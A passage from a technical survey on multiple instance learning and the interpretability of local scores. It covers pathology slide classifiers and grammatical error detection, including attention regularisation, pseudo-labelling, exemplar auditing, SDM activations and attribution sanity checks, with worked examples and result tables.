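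Arithmetic explains much of this. If the patch scores are correct, 1 for tumour and 0 for healthy tissue, their attention-weighted average equals the total attention on tumour. For that to equal the tumour's share of the slide, tumour patches must get the same attention, on average, as healthy ones. Attention concentrated on the tumour would make the prediction too high. Someone who trains on proportions should therefore look at the patch scores and ignore the attention.

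Squared error handles small tumours poorly because it hardly distinguishes a tumour share of 0.004 from 0, and the median share among Camelyon16 slides with tumour is 0.4%. D'Amato and colleagues trained on the fifth root of the share instead, which turns 0.004 into 0.33. The AUC for detecting slides with tumour rose from 0.708 to 0.851 for the attention model, but only from 0.712 to 0.743 for mean pooling.

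The fifth root is no longer a share, so correct patch scores no longer average to the target. The attention model can reach 0.33 by giving a tumour patch more than 100 times the weight of a healthy one, and the AUC of its attention weights did rise from 0.511 to 0.841. Mean pooling has no weights to adjust and can reach 0.33 only by raising the scores of healthy patches. (The paper's patch-level figures for the biopsies after this change are identical to its skin figures before it for three of the models, which looks like a copying error.)

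To imitate careless estimates, D'Amato and colleagues added random errors to the training shares. With errors of up to 30 percentage points in either direction, the patch AUC for mean pooling fell from 0.936 to 0.897 on breast surgery and from 0.982 to 0.945 on colon surgery. With errors of up to 50 points, it fell to 0.873 and 0.789. The method was surprisingly robust, given that the average share in the colon specimens was only about 13%. However, random errors partly cancel across slides. A pathologist who always draws the outline too generously would bias every target upward, and the networks would learn to mark the healthy margin as tumour.

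### When a few parts attract all the attention

An attention model can put most of its weight on a handful of patches that happen to be enough to predict the label. In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) try to correct this with counterfactual attention regularisation, which trains a second set of attention weights to push the prediction towards the opposite outcome. Both sets of weights apply to the same patch vectors and feed the same classifier, so any difference between the two predictions comes from the attention.

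For two classes, let z be the logit in favour of the true class under the main weights and z′ the logit under the second set. The loss is

L = L_class + α log(1 + exp(−(z − z′))) + λD(u, u′),

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss for the main prediction and u and u′ are the two sets of attention values before the softmax. The middle term rewards a gap between the predictions. D measures how far apart the attention values are, so the second set has to change the prediction with a small change in attention.

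The earlier slide has patch logits of 0.1 and 3.0 and attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which give z = 0.68. If the second set of attention weights is identical, the middle term is 0.69 when α is 1. If the second set moves to 0.95 and 0.05, z′ is 0.245 and the term falls to 0.50. If the main weights then move to 0.5 and 0.5, z rises to 1.55 and the term falls to 0.24. Training therefore moves the main attention towards patches that support the label and the second set away from them.

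With a linear classifier, the effect of patch j's attention value on the logit z is aⱼ(sⱼ − z), where aⱼ is the patch's weight and sⱼ is the logit it would give alone. For the second patch, the effect is 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.46. If its weight had already shrunk to 0.001, the effect would be about 0.003. So the penalty can do little to raise a weight that is already near zero, which is the situation it was meant to address.

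Chraki and colleagues tested the local scores on sets of handwritten digits, where the labeling rule determines which digits support the label and which oppose it. In "adjacent pairs", a set is positive if it contains two consecutive digits from 0 to 4. In "four bags", the class depends on whether the set contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve as a percentage, first for finding supporting digits, then averaged over finding supporting and finding opposing digits.

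| Local scores | Pairs, supporting | Pairs, both kinds | Four bags, supporting | Four bags, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based MIL, attention | 76.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| Attention-based MIL, each digit run alone | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Additive MIL, patch scores | 66.7 | 67.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| CAR-MIL, attention | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

The penalty helped on adjacent pairs, although results varied by about six points between runs. On four bags it didn't improve the detection of supporting digits. The large gain for both kinds, from 53.1 to 89.7, is mostly because ordinary attention cannot show opposing evidence. Running each digit alone through the unmodified model and recording the prediction gets 87.7 without retraining.

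On Camelyon16, the score for locating tumour patches rose from 93.2 to 94.8 when D was the average absolute difference between the attention values, but fell to 91.7 when D compared only their direction. ACMIL, an existing method that also tries to prevent attention from collapsing, reached 95.4. In the same experiments, TransMIL classified slides well, with an AUC of 0.999, but its attention located tumour poorly, scoring 28.2, and the penalty raised that only to 32.6.

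It is doubtful that the method spreads attention over more of the evidence. Chraki and colleagues describe its attention in the example slides as more concentrated than that of plain attention-based MIL. They also show that removing its most-attended patches hurts the prediction more. Both results are good signs if attention is meant to identify what the model uses, but they don't show that the model uses more of the tumour.

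The penalty also assumes that some reweighting of the patches would favour another outcome. On a healthy slide where every patch has the same logit, z equals z′ whatever the attention weights are, and the middle term stays at 0.69. Training can reduce this term only by finding or exaggerating differences between healthy patches.

### When some of the parts have labels

The FCE table above shows two ways to use token labels. The one that takes less work changes only the cut-off. It added about two points of F0.5 in that table, but the gain is much larger when the original cut-off is bad. For example, the version with wider filters marked far too many words, and its F0.5, calculated from its precision and recall, was about 30.2. A new cut-off raised this to 41.81.

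Moving the cut-off cannot change the order of the scores. If "to" scores higher than a real error, no cut-off will mark the error and leave out "to". Changing the order requires training on the token labels. The traced scores make this easy, because one can apply the ordinary classification loss to each of them:

L = average over tokens of −yₙ log σ(sₙ) − (1 − yₙ) log(1 − σ(sₙ)),

where yₙ is 1 if token n is an error. In "She go to school", the four terms are 0.47, 0.12, 0.47 and 0.24. Every token now affects the update, including "to", which the min-max loss ignored because its score was neither the highest nor the lowest.

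Schmaltz used sentence labels and token labels in sequence, first training the classifier on sentences and then fine-tuning it on tokens. Precision and recall were both higher than with the tuned cut-off, so the model ranked the words better. The FCE experiments used 1,000 token-labelled sentences to tune the cut-off and 28,700 to train the model, but tested no amounts in between, so they don't show how quickly results improve as token labels are added.

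The same parameters produce the token scores and the sentence score, so one could also add the two losses and train on a mixture of fully labelled and sentence-labelled examples. Both kinds of label would then need to follow the same convention. If the people who labelled sentences ignored punctuation errors and the people who labelled tokens marked them, a missing comma would count as an error in the token loss but not in the sentence loss.

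### Training on guessed labels

Every part of a negative input is negative, so a collection with only global labels already contains many labelled parts. In *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the problem as learning from partly labelled data. They use self-training, in which a classifier of parts repeatedly predicts labels for the unlabelled parts, called pseudo-labels, and trains on them as if they were true.

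Ordinary pseudo-labeling fails completely here because all the known labels are negative, so a classifier that labels every part negative fits them perfectly. Its pseudo-labels for the other parts are also all negative, and the next round of training reinforces them. Ma and colleagues prevent this by choosing the pseudo-labels under a global and a local constraint, both derived from the labels of the positive inputs. Requiring at least one positive part in each positive input would rule out the all-negative solution. A requirement on the total number of positives can do more, because it forces the classifier to label some parts it is unsure about.

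Ma and colleagues motivate the method by proving that the global label always carries less information than the local labels. For example, if an input has ten parts, each independently positive with probability 0.1, the local labels carry 4.69 bits and the global label carries 0.93. They conclude that classifying whole inputs wastes information. The proof is correct, but it compares the global label with local labels that nobody has. Pseudo-labels contain no information beyond the global labels, the inputs and the constraints. Their advantage is that they train the network on every part, including those that maximum pooling or attention would mostly ignore.

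Pseudo-labels can also come from an attention model or from a known proportion, and the results are mixed:

- CLAM, a slide classifier, treats its most-attended patches as tumour and its least-attended ones as healthy, and trains on both. When D'Amato and colleagues trained it on accurate tumour shares, its patch AUC on Camelyon16 was 0.959, compared with 0.915 for the plain attention model. With errors of up to 50 points on colon surgery it was 0.636, compared with 0.793. Its attention was mostly inverted there, so many of its pseudo-labels were probably the wrong way round.
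- WeSEG labels the highest-scoring p% of patches as tumour, where p is the known share. Its patch AUC was 0.918 on skin, well above the other methods, but only 0.680 on Camelyon16. It samples 30 patches from a slide at each step, and 0.4% of 30 is about a tenth of a patch.
- WENO trains a patch classifier on attention scores. Chraki and colleagues found that it located tumour on Camelyon16 slightly worse than the attention itself, 90.6 against 93.2. For predicting TP53 mutations in lung cancer, its AUC was 0.555, compared with 0.740 for plain attention-based MIL.

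The mutation result is probably due to a false assumption about the parts. Pseudo-labels treat each patch as positive or negative, but if a mutation's signs are spread over the slide, a single patch may be neither. In that case, the method trains on meaningless labels. WENO's results come from the developers of a competing method, but the gap is too large for tuning alone to explain.

Models that have to identify positive patches during training can also fail when those patches are rare. Castro-Macías and colleagues tested two such models, IIBMIL and VMIL. The models' AUCs were 0.974 and 0.938 on prostate biopsies, but 0.453 and 0.500 on Camelyon16, no better than guessing. The researchers attribute the failure to Camelyon16's larger slides and small proportion of tumour, which leave few positive patches to find.

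### What pretrained vectors already assume

Most of the methods in this section start from vectors that another network computed. This choice is also a prior, often a stronger one than any penalty, because a small layer on top of fixed vectors gives similar scores to parts with similar vectors. Using BERT therefore means assuming that words with similar BERT vectors are similarly likely to be errors.

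When this belief is right, the gains are large. Adding BERT to Schmaltz's classifier raised token F1 by eight points, while the min-max loss lowered it by three and a half points. Chraki and colleagues compared vectors from UNI, a network pretrained on pathology slides, with vectors from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs. The AUCs are percentages.

| Task | Method | Photograph vectors | Pathology vectors |
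|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer subtype | Attention-based MIL | 89.2 | 95.3 |
| Breast cancer subtype | CAR-MIL | 90.3 | 95.5 |
| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | Attention-based MIL | 68.2 | 74.0 |
| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | CAR-MIL | 70.4 | 78.1 |

The table shows the better of CAR-MIL's two distance measures where Chraki and colleagues report both. Changing the vectors added about five to eight points, and the penalty added between 0.2 and 4.1, so looking for better vectors before adding a penalty is probably the better use of limited time. These scores are for whole slides, and the comparison did not cover localisation.

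A penalty cannot add information that the vectors lack. If two patches have the same vector, any classifier of single patches gives them the same score, even if only one is tumour. Castro-Macías and colleagues had no suitable network for CT scans, so they used one trained on photographs. They suspect that this is why every method did worse on the scans than on the slides. Fine-tuning the pretrained network can add the missing information, but with only global labels it can also spread the label over all the parts, as seems to have happened when RoBERTa gave every word the same attention.

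### Choosing the strength without local labels

Every penalty here has a strength that must be set, and the best value varies. The table gives the AUC for whole inputs, as a percentage, from the experiments of Castro-Macías and colleagues with ordinary smooth attention. In the last row, λ rises from 0 to 1 five times during training, restarting from 0 each time.

| λ | CT scans | Prostate biopsies | Lymph nodes |
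|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| 0.1 | 88.6 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| 0.5 | 89.4 | 97.6 | 97.5 |
| 1 | 90.0 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Rising and restarting | 90.2 | 97.9 | 97.6 |

A penalty strength of 1 helped on the CT scans and hurt on both kinds of slide. The schedule was a reasonable compromise, since it did better than no penalty in all three collections. In the probabilistic version, λ = 1 means using the prior exactly as written. But it isn't a neutral choice, because doubling all the neighbour weights Aᵢⱼ would double the penalty at the same λ.

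Choosing the strength with the best global accuracy on held-out data can reject a penalty that damages the classifier, but it can also select the wrong local scores. For example, someone tuning CLAM on slide-level results would have accepted training it on the fifth root of the tumour share. D'Amato and colleagues found that this change raised its AUC for detecting Camelyon16 slides with tumour from 0.683 to 0.893, but lowered the AUC of its patch scores from 0.959 to 0.897.

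Global labels allow some checks on the parts. Under the standard MIL assumption, every word marked in a correct sentence is a false alarm, so one can measure the false-alarm rate without token labels. A penalty could pass this test by making the model mark nothing, so it makes sense to also check that most faulty sentences have at least one marked word. A rough estimate of how common errors are allows a third check. On FCE, it would have shown that the min-max loss was making an already strict model stricter. None of these checks can show whether the marked word in a faulty sentence is the right one.

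Planted errors can help choose the strength. One can change "goes" to "go" in some correct sentences and see which strength finds the changes best. The digit sets used by Chraki and colleagues serve the same purpose for slides. However, artificial errors may be easier to find or rarer than real ones, and the table above shows how much the best strength can change from one collection to another.

It also helps to train at several penalty strengths and compare the local labels. If a part keeps the same label at every strength, the data or the pretrained vectors support that label. Where the label changes, it depends on the penalty, and those parts are the best ones to show to a person.

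A labelled sample of only a hundred faulty FCE sentences contains roughly 340 wrong words, enough to estimate recall to within about five percentage points. That estimate would have been just precise enough to detect that the min-max loss had lowered recall from 36.7 to 29.1.

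## Tying a local prediction to labelled examples

A reviewer can check little from a word's score alone, but can more easily judge a comparison with a similar word that someone has already labelled. Schmaltz developed exemplar auditing to provide such comparisons. The method searches a support set of stored, labelled examples at prediction time, so editing those examples can change later decisions without retraining.

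### Finding the nearest stored word

Schmaltz's token scores come from 1,000 filters applied to frozen BERT vectors, so each token has a vector r of 1,000 filter values. For every token in a labelled collection, the support set holds r, the token's score s, its sentence and the sentence's label Y (+1 for a faulty sentence, −1 for a correct one). It also holds token labels if people have supplied them. The search for the closest vector uses Euclidean distance.

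In the three-filter version of "She go to school", the vector for "go" is (2.0, 0.2, 1.5). Suppose the support set contains "walk" from "He walk home", with vector (1.8, 0.3, 1.4), and "goes" from "She goes home", with vector (0.2, 0.9, 0.1). Their distances from "go" are 0.24 and 2.39, so the match is "walk", even though "goes" is a form of the same verb as "go".

The acceptance rule accepts a positive prediction only if the stored token also has a positive score and comes from a faulty sentence. If the network gave "walk" a positive score, the rule accepts "go" as an error. A stricter version, for support sets with token labels, requires the stored token itself to be a labelled error. Schmaltz suggests sending rejected predictions to a person.

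Some of the real matches are good enough for a teacher to cite as precedents. In the FCE essays, the model fine-tuned with the min-max loss marked "informations" in "There are some informations you have asked me about", and the nearest stored token was "informations" in another learner's sentence, at a distance of 34.0. For "at" in "giving an answer at this question", the match was "at" in "I'm going to reply at your question", at a distance of 63.3. The match for "in" in "booked in Palace Hotel" is less helpful. It came from "I would prefer to be accommodate in log cabins", and a label on that whole sentence couldn't show whether "in" was wrong or only "accommodate".

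The rule can only remove marks, so it cannot raise recall. On the FCE test essays, it raised the precision of the model trained on sentence labels from 47.67 to 56.79 and lowered recall from 36.70 to 26.74, which means it removed about half of the false alarms and about a quarter of the correct marks. F0.5 rose slightly for this model, from 44.98 to 46.37, but fell from 58.70 to 53.93 for the version trained on token labels, which already had a precision of 75.00.

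Max-pooling probably explains some of the lost correct marks. If "He walk home" had also contained a worse mistake, "walk" might not have had the highest value on any filter. It could then have nearly the same vector as before but a negative score, and the rule would reject "go".

### Replacing the score with a weighted vote

The acceptance rule keeps the network's score and gives one neighbour a veto. Schmaltz also replaced the score entirely with a K-nearest-neighbour (K-NN) model, in which the K closest stored tokens vote:

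f_KNN = β + Σₖ wₖ [tanh(sₖ) + γYₖ], with wₖ = exp(−dₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/τ).

Here dₖ is the distance to stored token k, and the weights wₖ sum to 1. The function tanh maps each stored score to between −1 and 1, so one extreme score cannot dominate the total. The label weight γ sets how much the human labels count relative to the network's stored predictions, β is a constant offset, and the temperature τ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. A positive total marks the token as an error. If each token has its own label, the stored token's label replaces Yₖ.

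For example, take three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, with τ = 1, γ = 0.5 and β = −0.2:

| Neighbour | Distance | Weight | Squashed prediction | Label | Vote | Weight × vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 1 | 0.705 | 0.9 | +1 | 1.4 | 0.988 |
| Second | 2 | 0.259 | 0.5 | +1 | 1.0 | 0.259 |
| Third | 4 | 0.035 | −0.6 | −1 | −1.1 | −0.039 |

The weighted votes add up to 1.21, and the offset brings the score to 1.01, so the model marks the token as an error.

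Suppose a teacher finds that the nearest neighbour's sentence was correct after all and changes its label to −1. Its vote drops from 1.4 to 0.4 and the score falls to 0.30, which is still positive. Relabelling the second neighbour as well only lowers the score to 0.04. Changing labels can't flip this decision because the stored predictions, which come from the uncorrected network, stay positive. The acceptance rule would reject the prediction after the first relabelling. That makes it better for someone who wants a correction to take effect at once, but a single wrong label can also make it reject a correct mark.

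The weights depend only on differences between distances. Neighbours at distances 101, 102 and 104 would get the same weights as neighbours at 1, 2 and 4, and the score would again be 1.01. The vote can therefore give a confident prediction for a token that resembles nothing in the support set, so Schmaltz treats the distance to the nearest match as a separate warning.

### How closely the vote follows the network

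Schmaltz fitted γ, β and τ to make the vote reproduce the network's outputs, without using the true token labels. With eight neighbours, the vote agreed with the network on 94.3% of 14,867 held-out tokens. A model that marked nothing would already agree on roughly 88%, because the network marks only about 12% of words as errors. On the error marks themselves, the agreement had an F0.5 of 76.4.

The vote was at least as good as the network at finding real errors. Its F0.5 was 48.1 on the same held-out sentences, against the network's 44.9, and 47.04 on the test essays, against 44.98. Averaging over several neighbours probably removes some noise, since a vote with only one neighbour scored 43.13 on the test essays. The exact distances mattered little, as giving all eight neighbours equal weight produced 94.2% agreement and an F0.5 of 50.5 on the held-out sentences. Schmaltz still preferred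 the distance weights because they rank the neighbours for a reader.

The network was more likely to be wrong when it disagreed with the vote, so disagreement is a useful warning that doesn't require token labels.

Only the last step is a simple weighting over examples, although Schmaltz describes the result as turning the deep network into one. BERT and the filters still compute the vectors, and the vote doesn't explain why they place "go" near "walk". The stored predictions also come from the network, and in the worked example they contribute more to the score (0.74) than the human labels do (0.46).

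### Changing the examples instead of the network

Adding correct news sentences to the test essays had led to many false alarms. One remedy is to retrain the network on news. Another is to leave it unchanged and add 50,000 correct news sentences to the support set. The table compares the two remedies, using only sentence labels.

| Network trained on | Decision | Support set | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
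|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | network alone | – | 21.84 | 36.65 | 23.76 |
| Essays | acceptance rule | essays | 29.19 | 26.74 | 28.66 |
| Essays | acceptance rule | essays and news | 56.39 | 23.52 | 44.07 |
| Essays | eight-neighbour vote | essays | 24.65 | 35.54 | 26.26 |
| Essays | eight-neighbour vote | essays and news | 43.64 | 30.91 | 40.32 |
| Essays and news | network alone | – | 26.64 | 40.13 | 28.56 |
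| Essays and news | acceptance rule | essays and news | 47.10 | 26.55 | 40.79 |
| Essays and news, min-max loss | network alone | – | 61.80 | 11.67 | 33.25 |
| Essays and news, min-max loss | acceptance rule | essays and news | 68.89 | 6.39 | 23.31 |

With only essays in the support set, the rule reached an F0.5 of 28.66. Adding the news sentences raised this to 44.07, so most of the gain came from the new examples. The network scores only slightly higher, 44.98, on essays alone. Retraining on the same news sentences gave 28.56, or 33.25 with the min-max loss.

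The test probably overstates the benefit of this update. All the added news sentences are correct, so the rule rejects every mark whose nearest match comes from the news. That works perfectly on the test news, which contains no errors. If a real news article contained "She go to school" and the nearest match was a news sentence, the rule would reject the mark, and this test could not detect the missed error. Someone who expects errors in the new kind of text should also add examples that contain them.

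In the last two rows, the rule lowered F0.5 from 33.25 to 23.31. After retraining with the min-max loss, the network already marked very few words, and the rule removed nearly half of its correct marks while raising precision only modestly. The rule makes sense when a model raises too many false alarms, but not when the model already misses most errors.

The update avoids retraining but needs more storage. Judging by the average sentence lengths in the test set, the essays fill the support set with roughly 440,000 tokens and the news adds about 1.3 million. At four bytes per number, the vectors grow from about 2 to 7 gigabytes. Schmaltz compared each new token with every stored one, which is feasible at this size, and suggested approximate search for larger collections.

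A second experiment, on film reviews, produced smaller gains. Crowd workers had edited reviews to reverse their sentiment, and the task was to find the words that made a review positive. A network trained on the original reviews had an F0.5 of 11.2 on the edited ones. The acceptance rule raised this to 15.8 when the support set contained original reviews and to 18.3 when it contained edited ones. Training a network on both kinds gave 22.0 without any rule. The stricter rule with token labels gave the highest score, 29.1, so here the precision of the stored labels mattered more than where the reviews came from.

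### Refusing to judge unfamiliar words

Another option is to make no prediction when the evidence is weak. Schmaltz accepted a prediction only if the vote was strong enough and the nearest match was close enough and came from a sentence whose label agreed with the vote. The limits for vote strength and match distance were averages over held-out tokens on which the vote and the network had agreed, so setting them required no token labels. The table shows their effect on the mixture of essays and news when the support set held only essays.

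| Limits | Tokens judged | F0.5 on those tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 26.3 |
| Strong vote | 44% | 46.5 |
| Close match | 9% | 42.6 |
| Both | 5% | 67.4 |

An F0.5 of 67.4 is far higher than 26.3, but it covers only 4,388 of 92,597 tokens, and errors among the other 95% don't lower it. In a 20-word sentence, the method would make a prediction for about one word on average. This could help someone choose a few trustworthy examples from a large collection, but a grammar checker needs to cover much more of the text.

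The distance limit also excludes some excellent matches. For the model with the min-max loss, a positive prediction needed a match within a distance of 53.3. The distance between "an answer at this question" and "reply at your question" was 63.3, so the method would have abstained on a correct prediction even though the match was almost perfect.

Schmaltz applied the same limits to whole film reviews by admitting a review only if about 10% of its tokens passed. Accuracy rose from 92.8% on all 488 reviews to 96.2% on the 78 admitted ones. On tweets, which the network had never seen in training, accuracy rose only from 77.8% to 81.4%, with 12% admitted. A further condition on the number of passing tokens admitted only one of the 4,750 tweets. The network labelled it correctly, but one tweet is too few to assess accuracy.

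### Resemblance and influence

A match shows only that two tokens have similar vectors in this network, not that the network marked "informations" because it had learned from the matched sentence. In the news experiment, Schmaltz added the 50,000 news sentences after training had finished, so they could not have influenced the network's scores, yet they became the nearest matches for many tokens.

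The match also depends on which network computed the vectors. For "giving" in "It isn't easy giving an answer", the min-max model's nearest match was "describing" in "It's very difficult describing all emotion I felt", which has the same construction. After training on token labels, the nearest match was the same word, in "his or her giving advice". Either match could be useful to a reader, but neither is the only correct precedent.

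*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for a language model that retrieves similar training data for its outputs. The paper requires the similarity scores to reflect the model's actual representation, and it explicitly makes no claim about training influence.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) defines influence as the change in a prediction that would result from altering or removing a training example. Retraining without the example tests this directly but usually takes too much compute. Influence functions instead estimate the effect of giving the example slightly more weight in training. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) treats retraining as the gold standard and puts methods based on vector similarity in a separate category.

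A training example's similarity to a word can easily be a poor guide to its influence on that word's score. If the training essays contain 50 sentences with "informations", removing the nearest one would hardly change the network, because it would learn the same thing from the other 49. Conversely, a correct sentence about the weather can lower the network's bias and so slightly change the score of every word, including words unlike any in that sentence.

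Even retraining doesn't give one definite answer, because the same data can produce different networks when training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an example's influence as the change it causes in the distribution of outputs over many training runs. Under this definition, an example can have influence by making the outputs more variable, even if their average stays the same.

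A stored example has a causal effect on a decision that uses the support set, as the relabelling in the worked example showed. An auditor can correctly say that the rule accepted a mark because of a particular stored sentence. The same claim about the network's own score would need evidence from training.

### Similarity, distance and magnitude

In 2025 Schmaltz built the warning signs from exemplar auditing into the function that produces a classifier's probabilities. The usual function, softmax, uses only the logits, so an input unlike anything in training can still get a probability near 1. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, replaces it with the SDM activation, which combines three quantities:

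- Similarity, q, counts how many of the nearest training examples in a row have the same class as the new prediction and were themselves classified correctly. The count stops at the first failure.
- Distance, d, is a number from 0 to 1 that compares the distance to the nearest training example with the distances for a held-out set of labelled examples. Despite its name, it is near 1 for close matches and 0 for an input farther away than anything in the held-out set.
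- Magnitude is the logit z, as in softmax.

The probability of class i is

(2 + q)^(d·zᵢ) / Σ_c (2 + q)^(d·z_c).

Softmax has the same form with the constant e ≈ 2.72 in place of 2 + q and with d = 1. Suppose the two classes have logits of 2 and 0:

| Similarity q | Distance d | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|
| softmax | softmax | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
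| 8 | 0 | 0.50 |

The new terms never change the predicted class unless d is 0, which produces a tie. They only make the probability more or less extreme, much like a softmax with a different temperature for each input.

Schmaltz keeps the language model fixed, trains a small convolutional layer on its internal vectors, and recalculates q and d for the training examples after every pass through the data. In these experiments, each stored example is a whole document or statement rather than a token, so a match can justify the global prediction but doesn't locate anything in the text.

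A second step decides which predictions to accept. The user chooses a target accuracy, here 95%, and the method searches the held-out set for a region of high similarity in which accuracy on each true class meets the target. It rejects all predictions outside that region. If it finds no such region, it rejects every prediction, which Schmaltz takes as a sign that the model is too weak or the data insufficient.

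Schmaltz tested this on two language models, Phi-3.5 with 3.8 billion parameters and Mixtral 8x7B with 47 billion. The table gives the accuracy on admitted inputs, with the approximate share admitted in brackets. The first column of results uses the language model's logits, and the second applies softmax to the output of a small trained layer like the one SDM uses. The third uses a Bayesian last layer, which represents uncertainty about its weights.

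| Language model | Test | Softmax | Softmax, added layer | Bayesian last layer | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Film reviews | 0.93 (98%) | 0.99 (84%) | 0.99 (82%) | 0.99 (68%) |
| Phi-3.5 | Tweets | 0.78 (96%) | 0.85 (10%) | 0.94 (7%) | 1.00 (under 2%) |
| Phi-3.5 | True or false statements | 0.84 (97%) | 0.87 (41%) | 0.88 (38%) | 1.00 (12%) |
| Mixtral | Film reviews | 0.93 (100%) | 0.99 (88%) | 0.99 (87%) | 0.99 (74%) |
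| Mixtral | Tweets | 0.68 (99%) | 0.87 (10%) | 0.96 (12%) | 0.95 (2%) |
| Mixtral | True or false statements | 0.73 (100%) | 0.89 (42%) | 0.94 (35%) | none admitted |

For the first two tests, the added layer was trained on film reviews, so the tweets were a new kind of text. The test statements also differed from the training statements, because a language model wrote the test statements and the training ones came from templates. SDM kept its accuracy near or above the target in every test where it admitted anything, but to do so it rejected nearly all the tweets and most of the statements.

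Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error would do. With Mixtral, the Bayesian layer was as accurate on tweets as SDM and admitted about six times as many. However, its negative classifications were right only 79% of the time, while SDM's were right 94.87% of the time, just under the target. For the statements, the perfect score with Phi-3.5 covers about 29 of 245, all of them true, so a fact-checker using SDM would never have received a reliable verdict of "false".

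The count q is, by design, sensitive to a single disagreeing neighbour. If the nearest training example is mislabelled, q is 0 even when the next 500 neighbours all agree, and the method rejects the input. That caution may be right in a hospital, but it makes accurate training labels more important than they would be for a vote among neighbours.

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025), a companion paper, explains that q and d replace the explicit vote because the network tends to be unreliable on inputs where the vote disagrees with it. The paper's method also lowers confidence when few comparable labelled examples exist. For a 95% target, its formula allows an error of 0.14 in an estimate based on 100 examples and 0.014 in one based on 10,000. However, the number of comparable examples is itself an assumption, because the method takes it to rise with similarity.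 Schmaltz reports using the approach to find labelling errors in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning for language models. These results come from the methods' developer, who founded the company Reexpress AI to work on them.

### Concepts that a pathologist can switch off

ProtoMIL, the slide classifier of Sun and colleagues, also uses examples to explain its predictions, but the examples illustrate concepts rather than individual predictions. (Rymarczyk and colleagues had earlier given the same name to a different slide classifier.) The concepts are the 2,048 features of a sparse autoencoder, of which about ten are active in a typical patch. Only 74 were active in any of the 7.7 million patches from Camelyon16 and PANDA, a collection of prostate biopsies. From a sample of 20,000 patches, the researchers collected the ten that most strongly activated each of these concepts and asked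 pathologists to name what those ten had in common.

The classifier is linear in the concepts. With aₚ for the attention on patch p, hₚᵢ for the activation of concept i in that patch and wᵢ for the concept's weight, the contribution of concept i to the slide's logit is

κᵢ = Σₚ wᵢaₚhₚᵢ.

The contributions and a constant add up exactly to the logit. Suppose a slide has two patches with attention 0.6 and 0.4. The first activates "tumour cells" at 2 and the second activates "out of focus" at 5, and the weights are 1.0 and 0.5. The contributions are then 0.6 × 2 × 1.0 = 1.2 for "tumour cells" and 0.4 × 5 × 0.5 = 1.0 for "out of focus". Nearly half of their total comes from a fault in the image, which a heatmap of the two patches might not reveal.

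A pathologist can then have the developers set that concept to zero and retrain the classifier. Sun and colleagues found three concepts without diagnostic value among the top ten contributors on PANDA, related to blur and the edges of the tissue. They removed these and other artefacts and trained again:

| Model | Camelyon16 accuracy | Camelyon16 AUC | PANDA accuracy | PANDA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
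| Attention-based MIL | 0.922 | 0.908 | 0.892 | 0.953 |
| CLAM | 0.915 | 0.966 | 0.884 | 0.979 |
| TransMIL | 0.938 | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.977 |
| Additive MIL | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.905 | 0.958 |
| ProtoMIL | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.970 |
| ProtoMIL, concepts removed | 0.926 | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.964 |

Removing the concepts hardly hurt performance. The accuracy gain on Camelyon16 amounts to two or three slides, and the AUC fell slightly on both collections. A more convincing test would use slides on which blur points to the wrong diagnosis and check whether the retrained model makes fewer mistakes. Setting a concept to zero guarantees it contributes nothing, but other concepts may still carry some of the same information.

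The pathologist judged that 75% of the concepts on Camelyon16 and 86% on PANDA each captured a single feature. Deleting one of the other concepts could remove a useful feature along with the artefact. The ten example patches may not reveal this, because they show the concept only where it is strongest, and a weaker activation in a new slide may look different. An exemplar avoids this problem because it is the stored case closest to the part in question.

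Deleting a concept requires retraining and changes the model for every slide, so it suits a fault that affects the whole collection, such as blur. Relabelling a stored token suits a mistake that a teacher finds in one sentence, because it takes effect immediately and changes decisions only for new tokens that match it.

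## Testing whether local scores can be trusted

Bad local scores may come from a bug in the code, a method that misdescribes the network, or a network that never learned to tell the parts apart. Different tests catch these faults. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the least computation, first checking that the local scores add up to the prediction, and to leave retraining until last.

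### Adding up the scores

If a method is supposed to satisfy completeness, the first check is to add up its contributions. For "She go to school", a total of −0.2 instead of 1.3 would show that the code had counted the bias once per token.

The sum of the scores also shows whether an approximation is good enough. For example, x₁x₂ rises by 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If integrated gradients uses ten steps and measures the slope at the start of each, the two inputs get 0.45 each, so their sum is 0.1 too low. With 100 steps, they get 0.495 each, and the error falls to 0.01. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that users of integrated gradients report the baseline and the number of steps, and a reader needs both to repeat this check.

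Local scores can add up to the correct total even when they are assigned to the wrong parts. For example, swapping the scores of "go" and "school" would leave the total unchanged. A wrong total is also not always a bug, since layer-wise relevance propagation loses some relevance to the biases by design.

### Deleting a part and putting it back

Deletion can produce scores and also test another method's scores against the network's behaviour. The table shows the effect of deleting each word in the three-filter example while keeping the other words' vectors fixed.

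| Deleted word | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | New logit | Drop | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.30 | 0 | 0 |
| go | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.76 | 2.06 | 2.6 |
| to | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.30 | 0 | 0 |
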